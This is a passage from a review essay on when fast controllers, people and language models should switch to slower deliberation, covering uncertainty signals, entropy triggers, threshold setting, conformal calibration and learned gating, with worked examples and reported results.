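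AESOP has no such simulation for judging danger. Given anomalies that an air taxi might meet, GPT-4 with step-by-step reasoning recognised 89% of the dangerous ones and called for an unnecessary diversion in 10% of the harmless cases. GPT-3.5, the model that the real drone used, recognised 82% and called for an unnecessary diversion in 28%. Misses accumulate across the two stages, so if the fast check catches 90% of dangerous scenes and the language model recognises 89% of those, the robot responds to only about 80%.

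A planner is in a worse position if it learned its model of the world from the same data as the fast controller, because inputs that are new to the controller are also new to the planner. Seo and colleagues show this with a simulated car that has to avoid two areas, one of which it never enters in the training data. When the planner imagined driving into that area, its model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place elsewhere. The predicted scene looked ordinary, so checking the scene alone would not have caught the error. Scoring the disagreement about the action that leads to the scene can expose it. Seo and colleagues therefore treat high disagreement as a kind of failure that the robot should avoid, and a fallback controller steers it back towards situations its model can predict. Here unfamiliarity is a reason to trust planning less, as it was in the running-score model.

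Another option is a slow mode that draws on knowledge from elsewhere, such as a language model trained on internet text or a person with experience. In *Adapting by Analogy* (Gupta, Admoni and Bajcsy, 2025), a robot arm that meets an unfamiliar object asks a human expert which known object it corresponds to. The expert might say that a pencil is like a pen, and the robot then retrieves what it learned to do with pens. If the retrieved examples suggest conflicting movements, the robot requests a more precise answer, and repeats this until the examples agree. A second uncertainty signal therefore controls when the slow mode stops. This signal detects ambiguity but not error, so if the expert matched the pencil to the wrong object, the examples could agree on the wrong movement.

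An alarm is also more useful when it indicates what to do next. Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, trained one model on videos of a robot reading gauges successfully and another on videos of known failures, such as a pipe blocking the view. A video that neither model predicts well counts as unfamiliar. The system distinguished successes, known failures and unfamiliar cases with over 90% accuracy. Engineers can prepare remedies for known failures, but the robot still needs a general response to unfamiliar cases.

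*Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) specifies a default action for an autonomous boat. After an alert adapted from AESOP's, a model that interprets images picks one of up to 15 short paths over open water, or holds position, until a human operator takes over, which can take more than 20 seconds. Models that answered in under ten seconds were almost as good at interpreting the scenes as slower ones. If the model answers too late or in an invalid form, or if no safe path exists, the boat holds its position. AESOP has no equivalent rule for a late answer. Its designers set K, the time allowed for an answer, at 4.3 seconds for the real drone, which covered 95% of 500 test queries. No answer took longer than that in flight, but they left what to do if one did to future work. A fixed default takes no further thought in an emergency, but it can be the wrong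 action. Christensen and colleagues note that stopping a vessel to wait for a human is not always possible and can increase the danger.

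## Doubt about one's own quick answer, in people and in language models

A check for unfamiliar inputs would probably not flag the bat-and-ball problem, a short question about the prices of two everyday objects. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the question is how much the ball costs. The answer that comes to mind first, 10 cents, is wrong, because the bat would then cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The mistake also doesn't lead to a failed prediction unless someone marks the answer. Any warning therefore has to come from how the answer arose, such as how easily it came to mind or whether another answer competed with it.

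### The feeling of rightness

Ackerman and Thompson (2017) define the feeling of rightness as the degree to which the first solution that comes to mind feels right. Psychologists study it with a procedure that Thompson and colleagues introduced in 2011. People answer a problem as fast as they can, rate how likely they are to be right, and then see the problem again with unlimited time. Researchers infer how much people used the slow mode from how long they take over the second answer and whether it differs from the first. Thompson and colleagues found that quick answers felt more right, and that people spent less time reconsidering them.

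Stewart, Risko and Fugelsang (2023), in *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning*, found the same pattern in 40 students who judged whether the conclusions of 48 short arguments followed from the premises. On a seven-point scale, the students rated first answers that they later changed 3.86 on average, and those they kept 5.35. They spent 20 seconds rethinking the answers they changed and 11 seconds on the others. The correlation between a student's ratings and rethinking times averaged −0.44.

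Stewart and colleagues slowed the computer mouse on half of the trials, which added about three seconds to giving the first answer. The ratings hardly differed (5.10 with the slow mouse, 5.12 without), which suggests that the feeling depends on how quickly a person thinks of an answer rather than how long they take to give it. If so, the signal is a by-product of answering, as a trigger's signal ideally should be.

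Whether the signal leads to better answers is less clear. With the normal mouse, students were right 62.7% of the time at first and 63.1% after thinking for as long as they liked. With the slow mouse, accuracy rose from 56.7% to 60.8%. The correlation also doesn't prove that a weak feeling of rightness makes people think longer, since a hard problem could cause both.

### Doubt in people who answer wrongly

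To find out whether people sense a mistake they don't correct, researchers compare a misleading problem with a similar one that contains no trap. *Cognitive Reflection, Decision Biases, and Response Times* uses this pair:

- A postcard and a pen cost 110 cents in total, and the postcard costs 100 cents more than the pen.
- A magazine and a banana cost 290 cents in total, and the magazine costs 200 cents.

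In both problems, the tempting answer comes from subtracting the second number from the first. This gives the right price for the banana, 90 cents, but gives 10 cents for the pen, which costs 5. Someone with no sense of the trap should be equally confident in both answers. *Bats, balls, and substitution sensitivity* (2013) found that people who gave the wrong answer to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than people solving a version without the trap.

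*Biased but in Doubt* reports results on a related kind of problem. A question might describe a group of 995 nurses and five doctors, and then a member who fits the stereotype of a doctor. The description suggests a doctor, but the numbers strongly favour a nurse. People answered 20% of such problems correctly, compared with 95% when the stereotype and the numbers agreed. Their confidence was about 10% lower on the conflicting problems. This drop often comes with slower responses, but neither effect is always present. *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether people detect the conflict when the group sizes are less unequal.

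A small average fall in confidence may not start the slow mode, and starting it may not change the answer. The post *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* quotes a question from a series of 59 studies by Meyer and Frederick, with 72,310 participants in all. The question stated the problem, with the prices in dollars, told people that the answer was $5, and asked them to enter the number 5. 23% still got it wrong. Some may not have read to the end, but Meyer, in an account from CUHK Business School, infers that first conclusions "can be very sticky" even when people have hardly thought about them.

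### How the fast mode can call for deliberation

A person seems to need both answers to notice that they conflict. Many theories of reasoning hold that the fast mode produces the tempting answer and that only the slow mode can produce the correct one. De Neys (2022) points out in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* that the slow mode must then work out its answer before anyone can detect a conflict. Using conflict to trigger slow thinking would therefore save no thinking, which was also the problem with comparing the variances of cached and planned values.

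The usual remedies run into the same difficulty. Some theorists assign the monitoring to a light form of deliberation. But if light deliberation can find the correct answer, full deliberation is unnecessary, and if it can't, it has nothing to compare with the tempting answer. Others add a third system to compare the two answers, but this system still needs the slow mode's answer, so De Neys objects that the proposal leads to an infinite regress. Running both modes all the time removes the need for a trigger, but then the fast mode no longer saves effort, which was the reason for having it.

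De Neys proposes dropping the assumption that only the slow mode can produce the correct answer. After years of arithmetic at school, a person may have practised the relevant principle so often that the correct answer also comes to mind without deliberation. The fast mode then contains two competing intuitions and can detect the conflict by itself. He cites experiments in which people gave their first answer under time pressure, often while remembering something else. Those who ended up with the correct answer had usually given it the first time. Lawson and colleagues found, in a large study of reasoning errors, that limiting people's opportunity to deliberate lowered accuracy only from 62% to 52%.

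His working model gives each intuition a strength between 0 and 1 and calculates an uncertainty, U, from the difference:

U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

where I₁ and I₂ are the two strengths. Deliberation starts when U reaches a threshold. If only one answer comes to mind, the other strength is zero. The table applies the formula to the bat-and-ball problem, with invented strengths and a threshold of 0.6.

| Strength of "10 cents" | Strength of "5 cents" | U | Result |
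|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Answers "10 cents" without deliberating |
| 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.8 | Deliberates |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.3 | Answers "5 cents" without deliberating |
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | Deliberates, because no answer comes to mind |

The top row fits people who answer wrongly but with reduced confidence. U would be 0.1 if "10 cents" had no rival. The weaker intuition raises it to 0.4, which is still below the threshold.

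U also determines when deliberation stops, which happens once one answer is clearly stronger than the other, whether or not it is correct. In the second row, a person who works through the sum and rejects "10 cents" might reduce its strength from 0.9 to 0.2. U then falls to 0.5, and she answers "5 cents". If she looks for a reason to believe "10 cents" and fails to find one, its strength might drop only to 0.75, which raises U to 0.95 and prolongs deliberation. If she instead finds a bad argument for "10 cents" that lowers the strength of "5 cents" to 0.4, U also falls to 0.5 and she stops with the wrong answer.

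Some conflicts never resolve, and De Neys suggests that people then give up because they have other things to do. He proposes that the formula for U might include the time spent. The model would then need an estimate of what else the person could do with that time, as Keramati and colleagues' rule does.

The formula also treats two faint intuitions like two strong ones, since U is 1 whether both strengths are 0.1 or both are 0.9. De Neys considers multiplying by the strengths:

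U = (1 − |I₁ − I₂|) × I₁ × I₂

This gives 0.01 for the faint pair and 0.81 for the strong one. But it gives zero whenever either strength is zero, so a person with no idea of the answer, or with one weak guess, would never deliberate. The model would need a separate rule for those cases. De Neys presents such refinements as speculation for experiments to test.

Several commentators replied that psychologists already had an account of when people start and stop thinking. Newman and Thompson (2023), in *Not feeling right about uncertainty monitoring*, argue that De Neys neglected research on the feeling of rightness. Ackerman and Morsanyi (2023), in *We know what stops you from thinking forever*, make a similar complaint about his treatment of confidence and rethinking. De Neys had accepted that a feeling of rightness serves the same purpose as U and suggested combining the two accounts. The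 two accounts can still give different results, since an answer that comes to mind easily may also have a strong rival. Dewey objects to De Neys's argument itself, holding that a theory can coherently reserve the *selection* of certain answers for the slow mode, even if the fast mode can produce them.

Experiments have not yet settled how deliberation starts in people. Purcell (2025) built six computational models of how intuition and deliberation interact, and the preliminary results suggest that the two may rely on similar processes. De Neys himself notes that there is little direct evidence that correct intuitions come from practice. If they do, the trigger depends on what the person has practised. Someone who never learned the relevant principle has no second intuition to compete with a strong wrong one, so U stays low and does not trigger deliberation.

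### Entropy and confidence in language models

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next, so its strengths are easier to observe than a person's. Two measures summarise how divided the model is. The top-answer probability is the probability of the likeliest option. Entropy, the measure of spread in the disagreement score for unfamiliar inputs, takes all the options into account:

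H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the options and p is the probability of each.

| Probabilities | Top-answer probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.57 bits |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.57 bits |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bits |
| 0.5, and 50 others at 0.01 each | 0.5 | 3.82 bits |

A program that starts longer reasoning whenever entropy exceeds 1.2 bits would accept the model's quick answer in the first case and reject it in the second. A rule requiring the top answer to have a probability of at least 0.6 would do the same. The top answer has the same probability in the last two rows, so a threshold on that probability would treat a two-way tie the same as one favourite with many unlikely alternatives.

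*Partial Reasoning in Language Models* (Da Luz, Brandão and colleagues, 2026) uses entropy to interrupt a model partway through its reasoning. In its method, PREGU, the model starts five separate attempts at a problem, and each attempt stops when the entropy of the next token first reaches 3 bits. The system then makes small random changes to the internal representation of the next token, and the model completes the solution from each version and scores the results. The system returns the highest-scoring answer.

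The tests used three small, old models. Da Luz and colleagues compared PREGU with Soft Reasoning, which searches in the same way but always from the beginning of the answer. On GSM-Hard, a set of difficult arithmetic word problems, accuracy rose from 28.2% to 35.2% with LLaMA-3-8B and from 25.8% to 32.7% with Mistral-7B. On three easier or more general tests, the change for these two models ranged from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 4.6. PREGU both stops at uncertain points and searches from the middle of a solution, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two differences. Stopping at random points instead would show how much the entropy signal contributes.

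The threshold can miss doubt between two answers. An entropy of 3 bits corresponds to eight equally likely tokens. A model evenly split between "5" and "10" for the price of the ball has an entropy of only 1 bit, so it would carry on without a search, even though De Neys's formula gives this case the maximum uncertainty. Entropy can also be high when a model is sure of the answer but could word the next sentence in many ways. Da Luz and colleagues found high entropy at words such as "For", "Given" and "Since", which they interpret as turning points in the reasoning, but many other phrasings would also fit there. They acknowledge that a badly chosen threshold can break up the reasoning too early or rarely trigger a search, and they leave measuring the extra computation to future work.

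### Doubt that matches the evidence

For an agent that searches the web, being divided can be the right response. If its sources contradict each other, it should hesitate between answers. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, therefore compare the model's uncertainty with that of the documents it has found. At each step, their fast monitor groups the five retrieved documents by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups, SE. It also averages the token entropy over the model's reasoning, RE. From past steps that belonged to successful searches, it has learned how much reasoning entropy to expect:

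expected RE = a × SE + b

The monitor raises an alarm if RE differs from its expected value by more than two standard deviations. Suppose a is 0.5, b is 0.4, the standard deviation is 0.1, and the model's reasoning entropy is 0.9. The results below use natural logarithms.

| The five documents | SE | Expected RE | Difference | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 0 | 0.40 | +0.50 | Alarm: unsure despite clear evidence |
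| Split three against two | 0.67 | 0.74 | +0.16 | No alarm |
| All disagree | 1.61 | 1.20 | −0.30 | Alarm: too confident for the evidence |

A fixed threshold on reasoning entropy would treat all three cases alike. It could never flag overconfidence, because it counts low entropy as a good sign.

An alarm starts a slower monitor, which retrieves two similar steps from past successes and two from past failures. A language model reads them, decides whether the agent has made a mistake, and if so suggests a correction. Sun and colleagues compared this design with a critic model that checked every step but had no memory of past successes and failures.

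| Agent | Average accuracy alone | With a critic at every step | With the two-level monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

For the first two agents, the two-level monitor added 3% to 7% to the running time, while the constant critic added 12% to 22%. The trigger saved time, but much of the improvement in accuracy came from what happened after it fired. On one of the four benchmarks, Tongyi-DeepResearch scored 51% alone and 62% with the full monitor. With the monitor but no memory of past searches, it scored 53%. When the trigger used only reasoning entropy, without the comparison to the documents, it scored 57%. These figures come from a sample of 100 questions, so the comparison added five correct answers, which could partly be chance.

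### A game-playing agent that stops to think

Bailo (2026) tested doubt alongside signs of poor progress in *System Switch*, using the shooting game Doom. The fast mode is a small model that gives a probability to each command on a list, such as attacking an enemy, collecting an item, opening a door or exploring, and picks one every half second of game time. The slow mode is a larger model, Qwen3.6, that reads a description of the situation and reasons in writing before it picks a command.

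Bailo first measured whether the fast models' confidence was informative, using 600 game situations in which a set of rules defined the correct commands. The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model is more confident in a random right answer than in a random wrong one, so 50% means its confidence is uninformative. Bailo then passed the 30% of decisions with the lowest confidence to the slow model, which was right 69% of the time on its own.

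| Fast model | Accuracy alone | AUROC | Accuracy after handing over 30% | Gain over handing over a random 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya, base version | 56% | 89% | 75% | 15 points |
| Laya, typed-decisions version | 59% | 77% | 67% | 5 points |
| Kev 9B | 60% | 61% | 62% | −1 point |
| Strands Decider | 59% | 60% | 60% | −2 points |

The four models were about equally accurate, but only the two versions of Laya gained from using confidence as the trigger. For the other two, handing over low-confidence decisions worked no better than handing over decisions chosen at random. The models with the best-calibrated confidence had middling AUROCs, so good calibration didn't guarantee an informative signal.

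Even the best signal was coarse. The base version of Laya was right in 98% of fights and never right when it should have left the level, and its confidence was high in fights and low at exits. Among situations of the same kind, the AUROC of its confidence was 52%, close to chance. The signal in effect separated the kinds of situation Laya handles well from those it handles badly, which was enough because its accuracy differed so much between them. Part of the signal also came from the fixed order in which the game listed the options. When Bailo shuffled the options, the gain over random handovers fell from 15 points to 7.

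These tests gave the slow model unlimited game time. It wrote about 1,300 tokens for a typical decision, far too many for an agent that must choose twice a second. In live play, Bailo therefore had the slow model think only when a gate opened, and let each thought guide a series of decisions. Any of five signals could open the gate:

- **Unsure:** the fast model's top-answer probability stays below a threshold for three decisions in a row.
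- **Stuck:** the player has moved less than 48 map units in five seconds, with no enemy in sight.
- **Blocked:** the game could not carry out three of the last six commands.
- **Looping:** at least 80% of decisions in the last 15 seconds were the same command.
- **No new ground:** the player has not entered a new square of the map for 15 seconds.

While the slow model thinks, the fast model keeps playing. The chosen command then overrides the fast model. In most versions, the agent commits to that command until it succeeds or proves impossible, the player suddenly takes heavy damage, or 45 seconds pass. As a control, Bailo kept the same gate and commitment but replaced the slow model's thinking with a fixed command to explore.

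Each version played three games of three minutes on the same map, 33 games in all. None reached the exit. The table gives averages per game for the main versions.

| Fast model and version | Map squares visited | Doors opened | Kills | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed-decisions Laya alone | 77 | 5.3 | 11.0 | 0.7 |
| Thinking without commitment, all signals | 61 | 5.0 | 9.3 | 0.7 |
| Thinking with commitment, unsure signal only | 66 | 8.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 |
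| Thinking with commitment, four progress signals | 83 | 8.7 | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| Thinking with commitment, all signals | 83 | 8.0 | 14.3 | 1.3 |
| Fixed command to explore, all signals | 83 | 9.7 | 10.7 | 2.7 |
| Base Laya alone | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thinking with commitment, all signals | 66 | 8.7 | 10.7 | 0.7 |
| Fixed command to explore, all signals | 81 | 9.0 | 9.7 | 3.7 |

For the typed-decisions version of Laya, the signs of poor progress seem to have been more useful than doubt. With the unsure signal alone, the agent covered less of the map than the fast model did without help, though it opened more doors. Adding the unsure signal to the other four made little difference. With only three games per version, however, Bailo concludes only that the signals affected when the agent stopped to think, not that they affected how well it played. The experiment also didn't test the four progress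 signals separately. Doubt mattered more for the base version of Laya, which on its own stood still throughout every game. Low confidence triggered 17 of its 28 thoughts, and the agent then began to play.

Thinking did not beat the fixed command at exploring the map or opening doors. Bailo concludes that most of that benefit came from committing to explore, whatever prompted the commitment. Gavenski and colleagues had also credited commitment for their FrozenLake agent's success, but they had no fixed-command control.

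The agent did die less often when it thought, averaging 1.3 deaths per game instead of 2.7 with one fast model and 0.7 instead of 3.7 with the other. Bailo warns that each difference could be due to chance, though both go the same way. The agent may also have died less because it explored less and so met fewer enemies, rather than because it made better decisions. The fixed command took effect at once and controlled more than three quarters of the agent's decisions, while the slow model's plans controlled about a quarter to a third.

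The slow model's written thoughts help explain why it added so little. In the three versions with commitment that differed only in their signals, plans failed 25 times, always because a closed door was in the way. Each time, the game displayed a suggestion to open the door. The slow model did so once, and in 17 cases it decided that it needed a key. Bailo had told it that some doors need keys, which was true on another map, and the description of the situation didn't include whether a door was locked. In a version without this advice, the slow model stopped looking for keys but went back to collecting items. So the gate could call the slow model at a suitable moment and still get a bad plan, because the slow model could have learned whether the door was locked only by trying it.

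The thinking was also slow. In the versions with both the advice and commitment, the slow model was busy for 38% to 70% of the game, and the image a plan was based on was typically 9 to 29 seconds old when the plan took effect.

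## Where the threshold is set, and by what

Most of the triggers described so far contain a number that someone chose, such as three squares around a dangerous object, 3 bits of entropy, or 15 seconds without reaching new ground. If the trigger fires too easily, the agent wastes time on false alarms, and if it fires too rarely, the agent misses decisions that needed planning. A short calculation gives the best setting, but it requires information that the signal doesn't contain.

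### The best threshold

Suppose planning always costs c, and gains L if the default choice was wrong and nothing if it was right. If p is the probability that the default is wrong, given the signal, then planning gains pL on average. The agent should plan if

pL > c, or equivalently p > c/L

For the driver who might find a route ten minutes faster, stopping for one minute to look is worthwhile if the chance of finding one is above 10%, and stopping for three minutes is worthwhile if the chance is above 30%.

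A surprise or uncertainty score is not itself a probability of error. To convert it, the agent needs the base rate, q, which is how often the default is wrong on decisions of this kind. It also needs the likelihood ratio, Λ, which is how many times more often the signal takes its current value when the default is wrong than when it is right. Bayes' rule combines the two:

p/(1 − p) = Λ × q/(1 − q)

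The condition p > c/L is the same as p/(1 − p) > c/(L − c), so the agent should plan if

Λ > [c/(L − c)] × [(1 − q)/q]

The table applies this with planning at a cost of 2.

| Gain from correcting an error, L | Base rate of error, q | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2.0 |
| 100 | 10% | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 1% | 24.8 |

In the first row, the agent should plan only if the signal is at least twice as typical of wrong defaults as of right ones. In the second, it should plan even if the signal is up to five times as typical of right defaults as of wrong ones, because the 10% error rate is well above c/L (2%).

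Suppose the signal follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 when the default is right and 2 when it is wrong. The best threshold on the signal is then 1.35 for the first row and 0.15 for the second. The higher threshold catches 74% of wrong defaults and raises a false alarm on 9% of right ones. The lower one catches 97% of wrong defaults but raises a false alarm on 44% of right ones. The signal is equally informative in both rows, which differ only in the base rate.

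The right threshold therefore depends on the stakes and the base rate, and a reading of 3 bits of surprise includes neither. Keramati and colleagues' value-of-information rule avoids part of the problem by using values and costs directly. The threshold formula also assumes that planning always corrects a wrong default. If planning does so only half the time, L is effectively 50 instead of 100, and the likelihood ratio needed in the first row doubles to about 4.1.

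### When errors are rare

A trigger can look accurate and still be wrong most of the times it fires. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 decisions, 1% of which need planning, and its trigger detects 90% of those but also fires on 5% of the rest. It fires 585 times in total, and 495 of those are false alarms.

| | Planning needed | Planning not needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 90 | 495 | 585 |
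| No alarm | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 90 of the 585 alarms are right, about 15%, and the trigger misses ten decisions that needed replanning. Whether this is good enough depends on how much the agent gains by replanning when it needs to (L), compared with the effort of planning once (c). If L is 100 and c is 2, acting on the alarms gains 9,000 and uses 1,170 in planning, for a net gain of 7,830. Planning on every decision would use 20,000 to gain 10,000. If L is only 10, acting on the alarms gains 900 but still uses 1,170, so the agent would do better to ignore them.

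If 10% of decisions needed planning, the same trigger would raise 1,350 alarms, and 900 would be right. Test results can therefore mislead if trouble is more common in the test set than in use. Ho and colleagues used 135 test videos for their gauge-reading robot, and 53 of them were unfamiliar. Such a test can measure how often a trigger detects unfamiliar videos, but not what share of its alarms would be right in ordinary use.

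### Estimating cost and benefit from experience

An agent that has no designer to supply c and L might estimate them from its own history. Boureau and colleagues propose that the brain does this with two rough quantities. Average reward per unit of time stands in for the cost of thinking, as in Keramati and colleagues' rule. Controllability, the extent to which actions determine outcomes, stands in for the benefit. One measure of it is the difference in reward between the best available action and a random one. They summarise the shortcut as

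net benefit of control ≈ controllability − average reward

where "control" means overriding a default response, for instance by planning.

Suppose four routes home take 20, 30, 30 and 40 minutes in the rush hour. The best route is ten minutes faster than a random one on average, so choosing carefully could save a lot of time. Late at night the routes take between 29 and 31 minutes and the best is only one minute faster than a random one, so the driver has little reason to plan even if something surprises her.

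Both quantities are easy to learn, and an agent can carry them over from one task to another. But Boureau and colleagues point out that average reward treats thinking as all-or-nothing, so it can't determine how much working memory to use. It also leaves out benefits that arrive later. For example, a manager who compared the immediate return from an hour of training an employee with her usual hourly return would miss most of the training's benefit.

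Controllability is also a flawed guide to planning because it compares the best action with a random one rather than the default. If the driver's usual route is already the 20-minute one, planning won't save her any time, however much the routes differ. Both quantities also describe a whole environment, so they can raise or lower the threshold in general, but the signal is still needed to identify which decisions need thought.

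The estimates can also be wrong for a new task. In experiments on learned helplessness, animals or people first experience outcomes they can't influence, and later stay passive in other tasks. Boureau and colleagues suggest that low estimates of controllability explain this. A trigger's threshold would then be too high for the new task because the agent learned it in an old one.

### Tuning on held-out cases

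A designer who has cases with known answers can try several thresholds and keep the one with the best results. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, a paper from 2026, gives an example of the trade-off. Its language model answers briefly if the probability it gives to the short mode is above a cut-off, and otherwise reasons at length. *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason* (2026) reports these results on 500 questions:

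| Cut-off | Questions answered briefly | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 62 | 83.8% |
| 0.70 | 155 | 82.2% |

Lowering the cut-off avoided long reasoning on 93 questions but lost eight correct answers. The lower cut-off is therefore better only if a correct answer is worth less than about 12 stretches of long reasoning, which means c/L is above 8.6%. The table doesn't show whether it is. The loss of eight answers out of 500 could also be partly due to chance, so the designer would need to test more questions to locate the best cut-off precisely.

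Tuning automatically accounts for the base rate if the held-out cases resemble those the agent will meet. If errors later become ten times as common, the tuned threshold will be too high. The designer also needs enough examples of the default going wrong, which are hard to collect when such errors are rare or dangerous.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that can set a threshold using only ordinary cases. The designer scores n of them and chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, α. The threshold is then

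threshold = the k-th smallest score, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

If a new ordinary case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the combined ranking. So the probability that the score is above the threshold is at most α, whatever the shape of the distribution.

With 45 calibration cases and α at 10%, k is 41.4 rounded up, or 42. A new ordinary case sets off the alarm only if it ranks among the top four of 46, which has a probability of 8.7%. Even setting the threshold at the highest of the 45 scores guarantees only a false-alarm rate of 1 in 46, or 2.2%. Guaranteeing a rate of 1% takes at least 99 calibration cases.

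The guarantee is an average over possible calibration sets, and it requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Ho and colleagues did not assume this for their robot, because lighting and operators' behaviour can change after calibration, and hardware can wear. They used the same kind of threshold, a chosen quantile of the calibration scores, without claiming the guarantee. They also gave each video a single score, the highest of any moment in it, so that one threshold applied to the whole video. If each moment were checked separately at a 5% false-alarm rate, ten independent checks would set off at least one alarm in about 40% of ordinary videos.

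The rule doesn't limit misses, because it doesn't depend on how new kinds of input score. A threshold with 5% false alarms catches all of them if they score much higher than ordinary cases, but misses 95% of them if they score the same. Ho and colleagues measured this on their 53 unfamiliar videos, using as the score the model's error in predicting the next image's internal representation.

| Quantile used as the threshold | Unfamiliar videos recognised |
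|---|---|
| 90% | 48 of 53 (91%) |
| 95% | 41 of 53 (77%) |
| 100%, the highest calibration score | 0 of 53 |

The choice of score mattered as much as the quantile. With thresholds at the 90% quantile, the seven scores tested flagged between 40% and 100% of the unfamiliar videos. The score that flagged all of them was a distance that allows for how the representations usually vary. It was prone to overfitting the calibration videos and could wrongly flag an unusual-looking success as unfamiliar.

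Someone still has to choose α. In the example above, a rate of 5% was acceptable when L was 100 but too high when L was 10, and calibration doesn't take L into account. Ho and colleagues give two answers about which error is worse. When explaining their thresholds, they call limiting false alarms more critical for safe deployment, but when discussing their results, they say false alarms are preferable to misses where safety is at stake.

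### Learning when to think

An agent can also learn from trial and error when thinking is worthwhile. *Learning to select computations*, presented at a conference in 2018, introduced an early general method for this, called Bayesian metalevel policy search. The exact value of a computation is usually too hard to calculate. But if more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, the improvement lies between two simpler quantities: the gain from taking one more step and then acting, and the value of perfect information. The method therefore estimates

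value = w₁ × (gain from one step) + w₂ × (value of perfect information) + w₃ × (value of perfect information about the relevant facts) − w₄ × (cost of the step)

and finds the weights by testing different ones on many simulated decisions. When computation was cheap, an accurate estimate drew mostly on perfect information, and when it was expensive, on the gain from one step. The learned rule reached 99.1% of the best possible performance in choosing between options, and 98.4% in planning problems small enough for the researchers to calculate the optimum.

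One of the paper's examples shows why a single step can be a poor guide. A manager has to decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1 and failing to evacuate one that is badly hit costs 20, so she should evacuate if the chance of serious damage is above 1/20, or 5%. This is the c/L rule with evacuation in place of planning.

Each city starts with a 10% chance of serious damage. If a weather simulation predicts none, the chance falls to exactly 5%, and cancelling the evacuation still gains nothing. A second such result lowers it to 3.3%, which makes cancelling the better choice. A rule that looks one step ahead therefore gives the first simulation no value, although running two would save 0.285 per city on average. The learned rule took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation, while running one took at least 15 minutes in the scenarios tested, so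 choosing simulations added almost no time.

Researchers have since trained language models to make a similar choice. The training method described earlier, from *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Sumers and Griffiths, 2024), weighs the benefit of reasoning against its length. It cut the number of tokens by 20% to 37% without lowering accuracy. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) trains a model to start each response with a token that selects short or long reasoning. The model used long reasoning 50% to 90% less often on several mathematics tests.

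Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026), in *Learning When to Think*, gave a small model three modes: answering as quickly as possible, reasoning briefly, and reasoning at length. On 500 competition problems, it used 41% fewer tokens than the original model and scored 78.2% instead of 79.6%. It mostly answered the easiest problems quickly and reasoned at length about the hardest, although nobody had given it the difficulty ratings.

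Such a model still has a threshold, but it is implicit in the rewards. For most of the training, a correct answer of 256 tokens earned 1.25 in the quickest mode and 1.00 in the longest. Even if long reasoning were always right, the quick mode would earn more on average as long as it was wrong less than 20% of the time. By choosing those rewards, Kassenaar and colleagues in effect chose c/L.

*AdaThinking-E* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) presents its method for training document-reading models as free from subjective human bias. The model learns to try both thinking and answering directly at first, and to commit to one later. After training, it thought before answering 27% of the questions in one set about charts and 62% in a harder set about text in images. But the training also uses thresholds set by hand, including one for how strongly the model must already favour a mode before training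 reinforces that preference. Lowering this threshold from 0.625 to 0.375 raised the share of questions on which the model thought in another chart test from 3.4% to 24.3%, while accuracy rose only from 88.4% to 89.1%.

### Learning when to replan

An agent that acts over many steps also has to decide when to replace its current plan. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2025), in *Learning When to Plan*, define the benefit as

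planning advantage = expected future reward with a new plan − expected future reward with the current plan

and the cost as the sum of tokens, delay and instability. Instability is the harm from changing course too often. They tested it by making a large model plan at fixed intervals in two environments, one of which was Crafter, a survival game similar to Minecraft. Planning at intermediate intervals worked better than planning at every step or never. In the other environment, a search through a partly hidden network, the agent that always planned also retraced its steps the most.

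Telling the model to plan only when necessary didn't work, since it tended to plan always or never. Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, first on examples that mixed planning with plain action and then by trial and error, with a penalty for the tokens in each plan. In the game Crafter, it scored 0.387, slightly above the 0.379 of an untrained model almost nine times its size, and used 85% fewer tokens. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of choosing when to plan from that of training on the game. The smaller model also beat a fairer control, which had the same two stages of training without any plans. The game paused while the model thought, so the results don't include any harm from delay.

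### Why the training can fail

A learned gate can settle on a single mode. Kassenaar and colleagues explain that a mode with a small advantage gets chosen more often, so training reinforces it more often, until the other modes disappear. When Wang and colleagues first used a standard training method, their model stopped thinking altogether. *Ada-RS* (2026) reports that simple training on preferred answers left a model thinking every time. Without the training stage that used examples, Paglieri and colleagues' agents did worse than agents that never planned.

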